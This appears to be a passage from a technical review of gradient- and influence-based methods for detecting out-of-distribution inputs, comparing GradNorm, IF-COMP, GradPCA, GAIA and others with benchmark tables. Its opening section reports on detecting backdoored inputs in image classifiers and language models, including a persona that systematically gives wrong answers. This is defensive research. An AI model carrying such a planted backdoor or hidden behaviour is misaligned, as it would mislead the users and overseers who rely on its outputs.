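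Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of attack and image dataset. They rated each defence from 0 to 1, with higher ratings for stopping attacks, lower ratings for reducing accuracy on normal inputs, and 0.5 for no defence. Their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best competing defence. They chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, so ratings in deployment would probably be lower. On backdoored language models, they achieved an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test.

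The proposed explanation is that a planted behaviour must leave normal predictions intact, so it should depend mainly on directions in which the loss on normal data is flat, while normal predictions depend more on the steep directions. If the gradients of two inputs lie in the spans of separate sets of Hessian eigenvectors, their weighted product is zero.

The researchers checked this on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. The 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient length for normal inputs. For backdoored inputs, the same share took 1,605 directions.

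This explanation doesn't directly apply to OOD inputs. Nobody trained the digit classifier to process cats separately from digits, and a picture of a cat passes through the same weights as a digit. The cat picture's gradient may or may not lie in flat directions.

Another test used language models that judge sums as true or false while playing one of two characters. Alice judges them correctly, while Bob adds one to the first digit of every answer. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, a version of the method that compares all the test inputs at once identified Bob's with an AUROC of 1. Both characters answer only "True" or "False", so their answers look alike. However, the prompt includes the character's name, so a simple comparison of the inputs could also separate them.

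The trusted set can be small. In one backdoor test on CIFAR-10, the class-based score reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted examples. The effect of contamination in the trusted set depends on its type. When 5% of the trusted examples contained the same backdoor as the test inputs, the AUROC of the mean correlation fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Examples with a different backdoor had almost no effect.

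### An observable without any label

For OOD detection, Lyons Keenan and colleagues give up the predicted label. They expect the model to spread its probability over several classes for many OOD inputs, and the loss on one class misses changes among the others. Their new observable is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output to the output at the sampled parameters:

D_x(w) = Σ_k p_k(x; w*) log (p_k(x; w*) / p_k(x; w))

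It measures how much the whole prediction changes and contains no label. It also has a mathematical property that they do not discuss. Differentiating with respect to w gives

∇D_x(w) = −Σ_k p_k(x; w*) ∇log p_k(x; w)

At w = w*, the gradient of the divergence is the average of the label gradients weighted by the model's own probabilities, which is always zero. This also follows because the divergence is never negative and equals zero at w*, so w* is a minimum.

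The classical influence formula and the weighted gradient product therefore both give zero for this observable, whatever the input and the trusted example. Any signal must come from higher-order terms, which the sampling method can detect because it measures actual changes in the output instead of derivatives at w*.

The leading term is the one given earlier for a small parameter change δ, ½ δᵀF_xδ, where F_x is the Fisher information matrix of the input. Kreer and colleagues give the covariance of two quadratic terms of this kind when δ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. If the trusted and test inputs both use the divergence, the result is

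Cov(D_x, D_x′) ≈ ½ tr(F_x Σ F_x′ Σ)

For a single parameter with variance 0.01, if F_x = 4 and F_x′ = 1, the divergences are 2δ² and 0.5δ². Their covariance is ½ × 4 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0002, although both gradients are zero.

This expression is never negative, because F_x, F_x′ and Σ have no negative eigenvalues. Trusted examples of different classes therefore no longer contribute with opposite signs, as they did with the predicted label. In the last layer, with equal variances and two classes, the predicted probabilities cancel from the correlation, leaving the squared cosine between the two feature vectors.

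The OOD experiments use the CCC, which also compares the average levels of the two traces. With equal variances, an input's average divergence is proportional to its Fisher trace, which is large when the model is uncertain about its prediction. Such an input can therefore have a low CCC with trusted examples that the model classifies confidently, even if its trace rises and falls with theirs. The score combines similarity to the trusted set with a measure of the model's uncertainty.

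### Results on OpenOOD

Lyons Keenan and colleagues evaluated this score on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark with near-OOD and far-OOD data for each training set. The training images guided the sampling, and 1,000 held-out validation images formed the trusted set. They tested an online version, which scores each input separately by its mean CCC with the trusted examples, and an offline version, which needs all the test inputs at once. The offline version turns the correlations among all inputs into distances, arranges the inputs on a low-dimensional map and measures how far each test input lies from its ten nearest trusted examples.

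The table gives AUROCs:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, online | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Functional attribution, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
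| Energy score | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 |

The online version did worse than nearest-neighbour distance in all four columns. It beat the maximum softmax probability only on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100. Some of the gaps are very small and the results have no error estimates, but they show no overall advantage over simpler scores.

The offline version had the highest AUROC in the table on far-OOD data for both training sets, but the lowest on near-OOD data. The comparison is not quite fair, because the other scores are computed for each input separately, while the offline version uses a map of all the test inputs, which depends on which inputs are included. A system that must decide immediately whether to trust a prediction can't use the offline version.

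OpenOOD results are available only for the divergence, so it isn't clear whether the divergence works better than the predicted label. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used predicted labels to map the inputs given to a backdoored CIFAR-10 model, and photographs of house numbers formed clusters away from the ordinary images. This agrees with the idea that OOD inputs have distinctive loss traces, but it is a visual result for one model and one OOD dataset.

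### The cost of sampling

For each draw of model parameters, the method takes a gradient step and then runs a forward pass on every trusted and test input. Scoring 12,000 images with a ResNet-18 and 2,000 draws took about 25 minutes on an H100, a fast data-centre processor, or 0.12 seconds per image. Lyons Keenan and colleagues estimate 0.015 seconds per image with 250 draws, which was enough in one of their backdoor tests.

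Language models take much longer. With 1,000 draws, each input took about 12 seconds on Gemma 2-2B (two billion parameters) and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B (eight billion). Detectors that use Gemma 2-2B's internal activations took about 0.1 seconds.

These averages divide the compute used for sampling across hundreds or thousands of inputs. If an input arrives later, its output must be computed at the same sampled parameters as for the trusted examples, so one must either store many copies of the model or repeat the sampling. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs little compute, then using their method only on the inputs it flags.

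### Considering every label

Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi (2024), in *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions*, consider every possible label instead of choosing one. They imagine adding the new input to the training data with each label in turn and refitting the model each time. If only one label is easy to fit, the model's prediction for that input is certain. If the model can fit any label easily, the training data do little to determine the correct one.

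The measure is the natural logarithm of the sum of the refitted probabilities, each of which is the probability of the label just added. With three classes and refitted probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01, the sum is 1.01 and its logarithm is 0.01. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 2.1 and the logarithm is 0.74.

Actual retraining doesn't work for large networks because they can memorise almost anything. Ng and colleagues took 60 images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST and paired each with every CIFAR-10 label in turn. For each pair, they retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 plus that image. The network always assigned the added label a probability close to 1, so the ten probabilities summed to about 10 for every image.

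They therefore limit how far refitting may change the weights and the predictions on the training data. Influence functions approximate the result of this restricted refitting. For an unlabelled input, the score, called IF-COMP, is

IF-COMP(x) = Σ_y p_y ∇ℓ(x, y)ᵀ G⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y)

IF-COMP scores an input x by its self-influence averaged over the labels, with G, the average Fisher matrix of the training inputs, replacing the Hessian. The score equals tr(G⁻¹F_x), where F_x is the Fisher matrix of x. If G were the identity matrix, this would be the Fisher trace. G⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which training inputs often have large gradients and more to directions in which they rarely do. IF-COMP therefore compares the input with the training data without the true label of either, since the labels used for G come from the model's own predictions.

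### How temperature affects IF-COMP

The word "Boltzmann" in the title refers to a temperature adjustment. Ng and colleagues multiply the logits by a constant β before applying softmax (this β is unrelated to the one in the sampling distribution). A small β makes the predictions less confident, so unlikely labels count more.

The CIFAR-10 experiments with IF-COMP used β = 0.001. With this value, if the ten logits lie between 0 and 20, every probability lies between 0.098 and 0.102. The labels then have almost equal weights, and the model's confidence hardly affects the score. In the last layer, the score becomes proportional to hᵀM⁻¹h, where h is the feature vector and M is the average of hhᵀ over the training inputs. This is a form of Mahalanobis distance measured from zero instead of from the mean, although the full method also uses the other layers.

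With this setting, IF-COMP reached an AUROC of 0.922 on near-OOD and 0.956 on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, higher than all 20 competing methods in OpenOOD. GradNorm reached only 0.549 and 0.576. IF-COMP also had the highest AUROCs for MNIST, 0.994 on near-OOD and 0.9997 on far-OOD data. For CIFAR-100, it reached 0.794 on both near-OOD and far-OOD data and ranked in the middle of the methods, below nearest-neighbour distance.

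The results depend on tuning with some OOD data. Ng and colleagues chose β using held-out OOD images whose classes did not appear in the test, which is OpenOOD's standard procedure. They used 2 for MNIST, 0.001 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100. These values vary so widely that they would be hard to guess without examples of OOD data.

To check the approximation, they fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model with the restricted objective on 60 images, trying every possible label for each. IF-COMP's correlation with the fine-tuning results was 0.928 for CIFAR-10 images and stayed at that level for CIFAR-100 images, but it fell considerably for MNIST digits. The score is a less accurate estimate of the effect of refitting for inputs far from the training data, but it may still rank them as anomalous, which is all that OOD detection requires.

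IF-COMP takes less computation than parameter sampling with many draws, but its running time grows with the number of classes because it computes a separate gradient for each label. With a ResNet-18 on an A40 processor, it took 0.016 seconds per image for ten classes and 0.19 seconds for 100. Computing a plain gradient norm was about five times as fast in both cases.

### Adversarial images

In 2020, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes combined influence functions with nearest neighbours to detect adversarial images, in a paper that Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite as related work. An adversarial image usually has a correct label among the model's classes, but the detector doesn't know it. As with a backdoor, the predicted label is still useful because it is the prediction the detector has to check.

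Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the offline version of their method on four types of adversarial attack against a CIFAR-10 model. The AUROC ranged from 0.880 to 0.982 and was highest for the stronger attacks. These results don't measure how well the method detects semantic shift.

### SG-OIF and its missing labels

*SG-OIF* (Rao, Jiang and Xu, 2025) reports high OOD detection scores for an influence method that runs during training. The method keeps a small set of reference points (anchors) and repeatedly updates an approximate product of the inverse Hessian and each anchor's gradient. A training example's influence score combines these products with the example's own loss gradient, giving less weight to anchors with unreliable numerical estimates.

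This design suits the paper's other main test, finding wrong labels, because every training example has a label. For OOD detection, Rao and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.931 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, 0.830 with CIFAR-100, and 0.891 on average over four datasets. This average was the highest of the 22 methods they compared.

The main text does not say which label an OOD image receives, or whether these images are used in training. The gradients depend on the label, and if the labels marked the images as OOD, the task would be a different one. The text also describes one column of the results table as classification accuracy, while the caption describes it as running time. Readers can't count these results as evidence that influence scores work on unlabelled inputs without knowing where the labels come from.

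## Do gradients add anything to the model's outputs and features?

A forward pass already gives a detector the feature vector h and the predicted probabilities p. A gradient score usually takes more computation, so it is worth using only if it separates ID from OOD inputs better than a score built from h and p. The input and the model's weights completely determine the gradient, so it contains no new information, but it could still summarise the existing information more usefully. This is doubtful for GradNorm, because one can compute the same score without a backward pass.

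### GradNorm as a product of two terms

GradNorm is the L1 norm of the last-layer gradient under the uniform label. Each entry of that gradient is an entry of p − u multiplied by an entry of h, so the norm splits into two factors:

‖h‖₁ · Σ_k |p_k − 1/C| = U · V

U is the size of the features, and V measures how far the prediction is from uniform. Both are available from a forward pass.

Huang and colleagues derived this themselves and used it to explain why GradNorm works. Both U and V tend to be larger for ID images, and their product captures what the researchers call "joint information" from the features and the output. Suppose two ID images have (U, V) values of (3, 1.9) and (5, 1.1), and two OOD images have (3.5, 1.2) and (2.5, 1.5). U alone ranks the ID image higher in three of the four ID–OOD pairs, and V alone does so in two. The products are 5.7 and 5.5 for the ID images and 4.2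 and 3.75 for the OOD images, so the product ranks the ID image higher in all four pairs.

Their ImageNet results follow this pattern. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with the average AUROC in the last column:

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U (features) | 77.84 | 61.90 | 76.42 | 67.84 | 71.00 | 0.747 |
| V (output) | 66.14 | 69.49 | 75.95 | 81.13 | 73.18 | 0.817 |
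| U · V (GradNorm) | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 | 0.863 |

Neither factor is clearly better than the energy score, which had an average FPR95 of 71.03% on this network. The product of the two factors beats each of them on every dataset.

Huang and colleagues also compared GradNorm with using the divergence D_KL(u‖p) itself as the score. GradNorm did much better, which they present as evidence for the value of gradients. But the divergence depends only on the model's output, while its gradient with respect to the last-layer weights also depends on the features. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of using a gradient from the benefit of knowing the feature size.

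### The case against the gradient

Igoe and colleagues argue that GradNorm's success comes entirely from combining features with outputs. They tested publicly available networks, each trained on MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10, with the other two datasets as OOD data, using 10,000 test images from each dataset. They compared seven gradient scores, each computed from the last layer and from all layers, with the output terms of GradNorm and ExGrad alone. Like GradNorm, ExGrad, the average length of the label gradients, splits into the feature size and an output term, Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k).

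The AUROCs below use last-layer gradients:

| ID data | OOD data | GradNorm | Its output term | ExGrad | Its output term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.896 | 0.974 | 0.963 | 0.972 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 0.971 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.913 | 0.928 | 0.921 | 0.925 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.995 | 0.948 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 0.735 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
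| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.926 | 0.955 | 0.931 | 0.956 |
| Mean | | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.925 | 0.933 |

The two output terms use neither gradients nor features, but they had the highest means of all the scores in this comparison, including those computed from all layers.

The differences between the means are small compared with the spread across pairs. GradNorm ranges from 0.735 to 0.995, with a standard deviation of 0.092, and its output term has a standard deviation of 0.064. A pair-by-pair comparison is therefore more informative. Each output term beats its gradient score on five of the six pairs, but the six pairs use only three networks. This is good evidence that these tasks don't require gradients, but weaker evidence that output terms are generally better.

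### Why feature size helps on ImageNet

On the ImageNet benchmark, with the same network that Huang and colleagues used, Igoe and colleagues found the reverse order, with an average AUROC of 0.864 for GradNorm and 0.816 for its output term alone. Feature size also improved the maximum softmax probability, from 0.792 to 0.821, and the energy score, from 0.827 to 0.879. The energy score here has its sign reversed so that high values indicate ID data. Feature size times energy, which was not derived from a gradient, beat GradNorm on all four OOD datasets.

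The two papers are therefore compatible. Huang and colleagues found that the product worked better on ImageNet than either of its factors. Igoe and colleagues showed that a forward pass is enough to compute both the product and a slightly better score.

Feature size improves detection for some networks and datasets but not others. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data, feature size alone had an AUROC of 0.995, and multiplying the output term by it raised that term's AUROC from 0.948 to 0.995. With SVHN as ID and MNIST as OOD, feature size alone reached only 0.606, and multiplying by it lowered the output term's AUROC from 0.811 to 0.735. Igoe and colleagues suggest that larger networks tend to be overconfident, which makes their outputs less reliable and their features more important.

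Igoe and colleagues also varied how they measured feature size, combining twelve norms with four output scores. The best combination on ImageNet used energy and a norm with exponent 0.3, (Σ_j |h_j|^0.3)^(1/0.3), and reached an AUROC of 0.917. For a given L1 norm, this norm is larger when the input activates more features. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have an L1 norm of 4, but with exponent 0.3 their norms are 4 and about 102. Igoe and colleagues chose this norm using the test data, which they acknowledge makes the comparison unfair.

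ExGrad's output term, reversed so that large values indicate ID data, did worse on ImageNet when multiplied by feature size. The product's AUROCs on the four datasets were 0.748, 0.787, 0.729 and 0.729, almost the same as the 0.743, 0.787, 0.728 and 0.728 that Huang and colleagues found for feature size alone. The output term therefore seems to have had almost no effect on the ranking. This would happen if the code averaged p_k(1 − p_k) over the 1,000 classes instead of summing it, because the reversed term would then always lie between 0.999 and 1. If so, the result doesn't show how the intended product performs.

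### Do gradients from earlier layers help?

The factorisation into U and V applies only to the last layer. For an earlier layer, the gradient combines that layer's input activations with an error signal backpropagated from the output. This signal depends on all the weights in between, so h and p are not enough to compute it. If gradients add information to the outputs and final features, it should appear in these earlier layers.

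Lee and AlRegib's argument that unfamiliar inputs require new features, and so larger updates, depends on these layers. Igoe and colleagues call this argument the feature-extraction hypothesis. They object that fitting one input to an artificial label requires no new features. The network only has to change its output for that input, and the loss doesn't penalize it for making worse predictions on others.

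The BatchGrad score was designed to test the hypothesis. It adds the losses on one correctly labelled training image from each class to the loss on the test input, then averages the length of the combined gradient over the test input's possible labels. Fitting all these images well at once requires a real mapping from images to classes. If gradients detect missing features, BatchGrad should therefore work better with all layers than with the last layer alone. Instead, its mean AUROC was 0.787 with all layers and 0.925 with the last layer alone.

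This test is weaker evidence than the means suggest, because the whole difference comes from one network. On the four pairs with MNIST or SVHN as the ID data, the two versions differ by at most 0.025, and each is ahead on some pairs. On the CIFAR-10 network, the version with all layers scored 0.505 and 0.502, which is about chance level.

The design of BatchGrad may explain these two values. Let G be the summed gradient of the training images, and suppose it is the same for every test input. If every entry of G is larger in size than the matching entry of the test gradient, adding the test gradient changes the L1 norm by an amount that is linear in that gradient. The label gradients average to zero over the labels, so this change does too. For example, suppose one parameter has G = 10 and a test input has label gradients of −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1. The average L1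 norm is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 19 = 10, the same as for G alone. Under the same conditions, every other test input would also score 10, so the detector would do no better than chance, whatever the earlier layers contain.

For most of the other scores, using all layers instead of only the last changed the mean AUROC by about 0.02 or less in either direction, but results on individual dataset pairs sometimes changed much more. One of these scores weights each label's squared gradient length by the logarithm of its probability. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and MNIST as the OOD data, its AUROC rose from 0.870 for the last layer to 0.947 for all layers, higher than any output score on that pair. On SVHN against MNIST, it fell from 0.749 to 0.710. Earlier layers can add useful information, but a single norm over all layers does not reliably capture it. This is consistent with GradNorm's own ImageNet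 results, where the last layer alone worked best.

### GradPCA and the direction of the gradient

Newer methods use the direction or structure of a gradient instead of its size. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a new input's gradient points in the same directions as the gradients of the training data. It differentiates the model's output instead of a loss, so it needs no substitute label for the new input, though it does need class labels for the training data.

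The method builds on a pattern in the neural tangent kernel, the table of dot products between the output gradients of each pair of training inputs. In well-trained classifiers, these dot products tend to be large for two inputs of the same class and small for inputs of different classes. The gradients of ID inputs therefore lie close to a space with about as many dimensions as there are classes, even though each gradient may have millions of entries.

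GradPCA first averages the training gradients within each class and subtracts the overall average g̅ from each class average. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the main directions in which the class averages differ. For a new input with gradient g, the method subtracts g̅ and projects the result onto these directions. If P is the projection, the score is

s(x) = ‖P(g − g̅)‖ / ‖g − g̅‖

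This score is the cosine of the angle between the centred gradient and the training directions, and low values indicate OOD data. If the training directions span only the first axis and the centred gradient is (3, 4), the score is 3/5 = 0.6. A centred gradient of (30, 40) gets the same score, so the score no longer depends on the gradient's length.

Seleznova and colleagues also prove that, for detectors of this type, an input must be OOD if its vector has any component outside the space spanned by the vectors of all possible ID inputs. OOD inputs can also lie inside that space, and if the ID vectors span the whole representation space, the detector finds no OOD inputs. In practice, the ID space has to be estimated from data, and the guarantee then holds only for scores low enough to allow for the estimation error. The theorem applies to any continuous representation of the input, so it supports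 PCA on features as much as PCA on gradients.

They prefer gradients because these have far more dimensions, which should make it harder for an OOD input to fall inside the ID space by accident. The default version of their method, however, appears to lose this advantage. According to the implementation details, it adds up the logits and differentiates the sum with respect to the weights of the final classifier layer. Since f_k = Σ_j W_kj h_j + b_k,

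∂(Σ_k f_k) / ∂W_kj = h_j

The derivative is the same for every class k, so the gradient is the feature vector h repeated C times. The repetition multiplies every length by √C, a factor that cancels from the score. The biases contribute only constants, which disappear when the average is subtracted. GradPCA's default score is then PCA on the features, which can be computed with only a forward pass. Elsewhere the paper describes a default that uses only the largest logit. Its gradient contains h in the position of the predicted class and zeros everywhere else, so it also needs only a forward pass.

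GradPCA's score still can't be computed from U and V alone, because it depends on the direction in which h differs from the average features, and U and V don't determine that direction. Seleznova and colleagues estimate that storing the directions for ImageNet takes up to 7.5 gigabytes, which corresponds to about two million numbers per direction, or about 2,000 features repeated 1,000 times. Storing each feature once would take a thousandth of the space, which changes the practical case for the method.

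The default method's success would then come from the features. The method had a higher average AUROC than Revisited PCA, a 2023 method that applies PCA to the same layer's features, on both ImageNet networks (0.821 against 0.749, and 0.902 against 0.874). Gradients can't explain this difference if both methods use only h. The class averages might explain it, since they use the training labels.

Versions of GradPCA that use earlier layers are a better test of what gradients add. On a CIFAR-10 network pretrained on a much larger image collection, the default version had an average FPR95 of 20.15%. Using gradients from the network's fourth block lowered this to 10.43% and raised the AUROC from 0.960 to 0.980. Nearest-neighbour distance, which uses only the final features, did better on the same network, with an FPR95 of 4.85% and an AUROC of 0.990. A more computationally demanding version of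 GradPCA, which analyses the gradients of a batch of training images instead of class averages, reached an FPR95 of 3.00%. This is the strongest result for gradients in these experiments, but it comes from one network with ten classes, and Seleznova and colleagues consider this version impractical when there are many classes.

### GradOrth, GAIA and GROOD

Seleznova and colleagues describe GradOrth, a 2023 method, and reimplemented it for their tests. Like GradNorm, it computes the last-layer loss gradient using a uniform label in place of the true one. It then projects this gradient onto the main directions of the last layer's input activations on ID data. A small projection suggests an OOD input.

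GradOrth also reduces to quantities from a forward pass. The last-layer gradient is (p − u)hᵀ, so projecting its feature side gives (p − u)(Ph)ᵀ, where P is the projection onto the ID directions. The Euclidean length of the result is

‖p − u‖₂ · ‖Ph‖₂

Apart from the choice of norm, this differs from GradNorm's product only in the feature term, which counts just the part of h that lies in directions common in ID data. Dividing by the length of the whole gradient, as GradPCA does, cancels the output term and leaves ‖Ph‖₂ / ‖h‖₂. Seleznova and colleagues criticise GradOrth for applying directions found in the activations to gradients without a formal justification. The formula provides that justification for the last layer, because every row of the gradient there is a multiple of h.

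GAIA, also from 2023, uses gradients with respect to the input, or attribution maps built from them. An attribution map shows how strongly each part of an image influences the model's output. GAIA explains the output the model gave, so it needs no true label. It looks for irregularities in these maps, on the assumption that OOD inputs produce abnormal ones.

GAIA can't be reduced to U and V, because an input gradient depends on how the features respond to small changes in the input, and this can differ between two inputs with identical features. Suppose a network's only feature is h = x₁x₂. The inputs (1, 6) and (2, 3) both give h = 6 and therefore the same prediction, but the gradients of h are (6, 1) and (3, 2). An input-gradient method can tell these inputs apart, but a score based only on h and p can't.

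Seleznova and colleagues tested two versions of GAIA, GAIA-A and GAIA-Z, and found that GAIA's results varied more than those of most other methods. On a CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch, GAIA-Z had the highest average AUROC, 0.971, compared with 0.941 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.909 for energy. On a CIFAR-100 network trained from scratch, GAIA-Z averaged 0.886, compared with 0.843 for energy, but its FPR95 was 13% on house numbers and 88% on iSUN, a set of scenes. On the pretrained ImageNet network, GAIA-A's AUROC was 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

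Seleznova and colleagues describe GROOD, published in 2025, as computing gradients with respect to a synthetic OOD prototype, an artificial point that stands for OOD data. GROOD scores an input by the distance from its gradient to the nearest gradients of other examples. The prototype partly replaces the label by providing something other than the model's classes to compare the input with.

Whether GROOD needs backpropagation depends on where the prototype lies. Suppose it is a point o in the space of final features and the loss depends on the squared distance ‖h − o‖². The derivative of this distance with respect to o is −2(h − o), so one can calculate the gradient from h, the prototypes and the resulting class probabilities, without backpropagation. The score is again not a product of U and V, but it would still be a function of the features. The experiments by Seleznova and colleagues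 did not include GROOD, so they don't show how it compares with the other methods.

### How gradient scores compare now

Seleznova and colleagues compared their method with more than a dozen others, using publicly available networks and the same settings for each method throughout. For each training set, they used one network that had first trained on a larger image collection ("pretrained") and one trained from scratch. The table shows average AUROCs for some of the methods:

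| Score | Based on | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | output | 0.862 | 0.906 | 0.821 | 0.617 | 0.715 |
| Energy | output | 0.780 | 0.909 | 0.855 | 0.676 | 0.839 |
| DICE | output, after removing small last-layer weights | 0.347 | 0.887 | 0.932 | 0.706 | 0.917 |
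| Nearest-neighbour distance | features | 0.990 | 0.941 | 0.922 | 0.730 | 0.613 |
| Mahalanobis | features | 0.984 | 0.904 | 0.907 | 0.747 | 0.436 |
| GradOrth | last-layer gradient | 0.797 | 0.920 | 0.929 | 0.661 | 0.903 |
| GAIA-A | input gradient | 0.940 | 0.962 | 0.813 | 0.474 | 0.878 |
| GAIA-Z | input gradient | 0.735 | 0.971 | 0.640 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| GradPCA (default) | last-layer gradient | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.940 | 0.821 | 0.902 |

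No source of information is best on every network. Nearest-neighbour distance leads on the pretrained CIFAR-10 network, GAIA-Z on the CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch, and DICE on the ImageNet network trained from scratch. GradPCA has the highest AUROC in the table on the other two networks, although kernel PCA, which applies PCA to transformed features, reached a higher AUROC of 0.954 on pretrained CIFAR-100.

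How a network was trained seems to matter as much as the type of score. Seleznova and colleagues observe that methods comparing an input with the structure of the training data tend to do better on pretrained networks, while methods that look for abnormal behaviour, such as low confidence or irregular attributions, tend to do better on networks trained from scratch. The ImageNet results fit this pattern only partly, since the energy score did much worse than GradPCA on both networks.

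GradPCA's main strength is consistency, because it never fails badly. But by AUROC it ranks fourth on the pretrained CIFAR-10 network and sixth on the one trained from scratch, so Seleznova and colleagues overstate its results when they claim that it ranks in the top three "in virtually every setting". Their comparison uses fixed settings, which may put methods that need tuning at a disadvantage. It also leaves out GradNorm and relies on a reimplementation of GradOrth, whose creators released no code. The kernel PCA results on the pretrained networks are practically identical for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which suggests a copying error.

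The OpenOOD results described earlier give no more support for using gradient size, since GradNorm did little better than chance on CIFAR-10. IF-COMP did best there, but its settings make its last-layer part close to a Mahalanobis distance on the features. The online version of functional attribution did worse than nearest-neighbour distance.

Gradient methods can be slow, but they aren't always the slowest. On an RTX A6000 GPU, Seleznova and colleagues measured about 460 to 480 ImageNet images per second for energy, 250 to 300 for GAIA-A, 100 to 130 for GradPCA and just under 90 for nearest-neighbour distance. GradPCA could probably run much faster if it used the features directly. On CIFAR images, GradPCA kept pace with many output scores, but GAIA-A processed only about 130 to 250 images per second, compared with 2,600 to 5,800 for energy.

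## Do models trained without labels avoid the problem?

When a model is trained without labels, its loss depends only on the input and the parameters, so one can compute the gradient for any new input exactly as in training. This solves the missing-label problem, but a detector still needs a score that separates ID from OOD inputs. The most obvious score, the loss itself, can be lower for OOD inputs than for ID inputs.

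### The input is its own target

A generative model estimates the probability density p(x) of its training data, and its usual loss is −log p(x). An autoencoder compresses the input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. If x̂ is the reconstruction, a common loss is ½‖x̂ − x‖², whose derivative with respect to the output is

x̂ − x

The gradient at the autoencoder's output is the reconstruction minus the input, which has the same form as the classifier's residual p − e_y, with the input in place of the label. If two pixels have the values 0.8 and 0.2 and the autoencoder returns 0.6 and 0.3, the gradient is (−0.2, 0.1). For a picture of a cat, the target is the picture's own pixels, even if the autoencoder was trained only on digits.

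Generative models differ in how they compute p(x). Normalising flows, such as Glow, pass the image through invertible steps and give log p(x) exactly. A variational autoencoder (VAE) turns each input into a distribution over codes. Its loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for distributions that differ from a fixed one, and gives only a bound on log p(x). Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images and also give a bound.

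### OOD images can have a higher likelihood

If a model has learned p(x) well, it should assign OOD inputs a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found the opposite on several pairs of image datasets. They measured bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean a higher likelihood. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 on CIFAR-10 test images but 2.389 on SVHN's house numbers. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST averaged 2.958 on its own test images and 1.833 on MNIST digits.

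The effect also appeared in a VAE and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. Averaging five Glow models left it almost unchanged, and it persisted throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. When the datasets were swapped, however, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the variance of the data. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's pixels vary less around them. Their derivation is approximate and covers a simplified version of Glow, but it agrees with a test in which moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets.

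The same effect occurs in a small model. Suppose the model treats each pixel of a 100-pixel image as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which training has set to 1. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is −½‖x‖². For ID images, ‖x‖² is about 100. For OOD images whose pixels have mean 0 and half the standard deviation, it is about 25, so their log-likelihood is higher by about 37.5. An all-zero image has the highest likelihood, although the model would practically never generate one. Nalisnick and colleagues likewise found that constant images had the highest likelihood under their CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

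The typicality test, which Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019, therefore flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. Its score is the distance between log p(x) and the average log-likelihood of ID data.

### What the gradient adds to the likelihood

In the small model, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to σ is ‖x‖² − 100. It averages zero for ID images, with a standard deviation of about 14, and is about −75 for the OOD images. The size of the gradient therefore separates the two groups, even though the OOD images have the higher likelihood.

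With one parameter, the gradient test is no better than the typicality test, because the derivative is exactly twice the distance that the typicality test measures. Suppose instead that the model has one σ for the first 50 pixels and another for the rest. An image whose two halves contribute 80 and 20 to ‖x‖² has an exactly average likelihood, so the typicality test accepts it. But the two derivatives are 30 and −30, each three standard deviations from zero. In a network with millions of parameters, the gradient can reveal many deviations that cancel out in the total likelihood.

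*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector based on this gradient. The intuition is that training has made the gradient small for familiar data, so an OOD input should produce a larger one. But at a minimum of the training loss, only the average gradient is zero, and individual ID inputs can still have large gradients, as the standard deviation of 14 shows. The detector therefore has to compare each gradient with its normal variation.

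The Fisher information metric does this:

‖∇ log p(x)‖²_F = ∇ log p(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇ log p(x)

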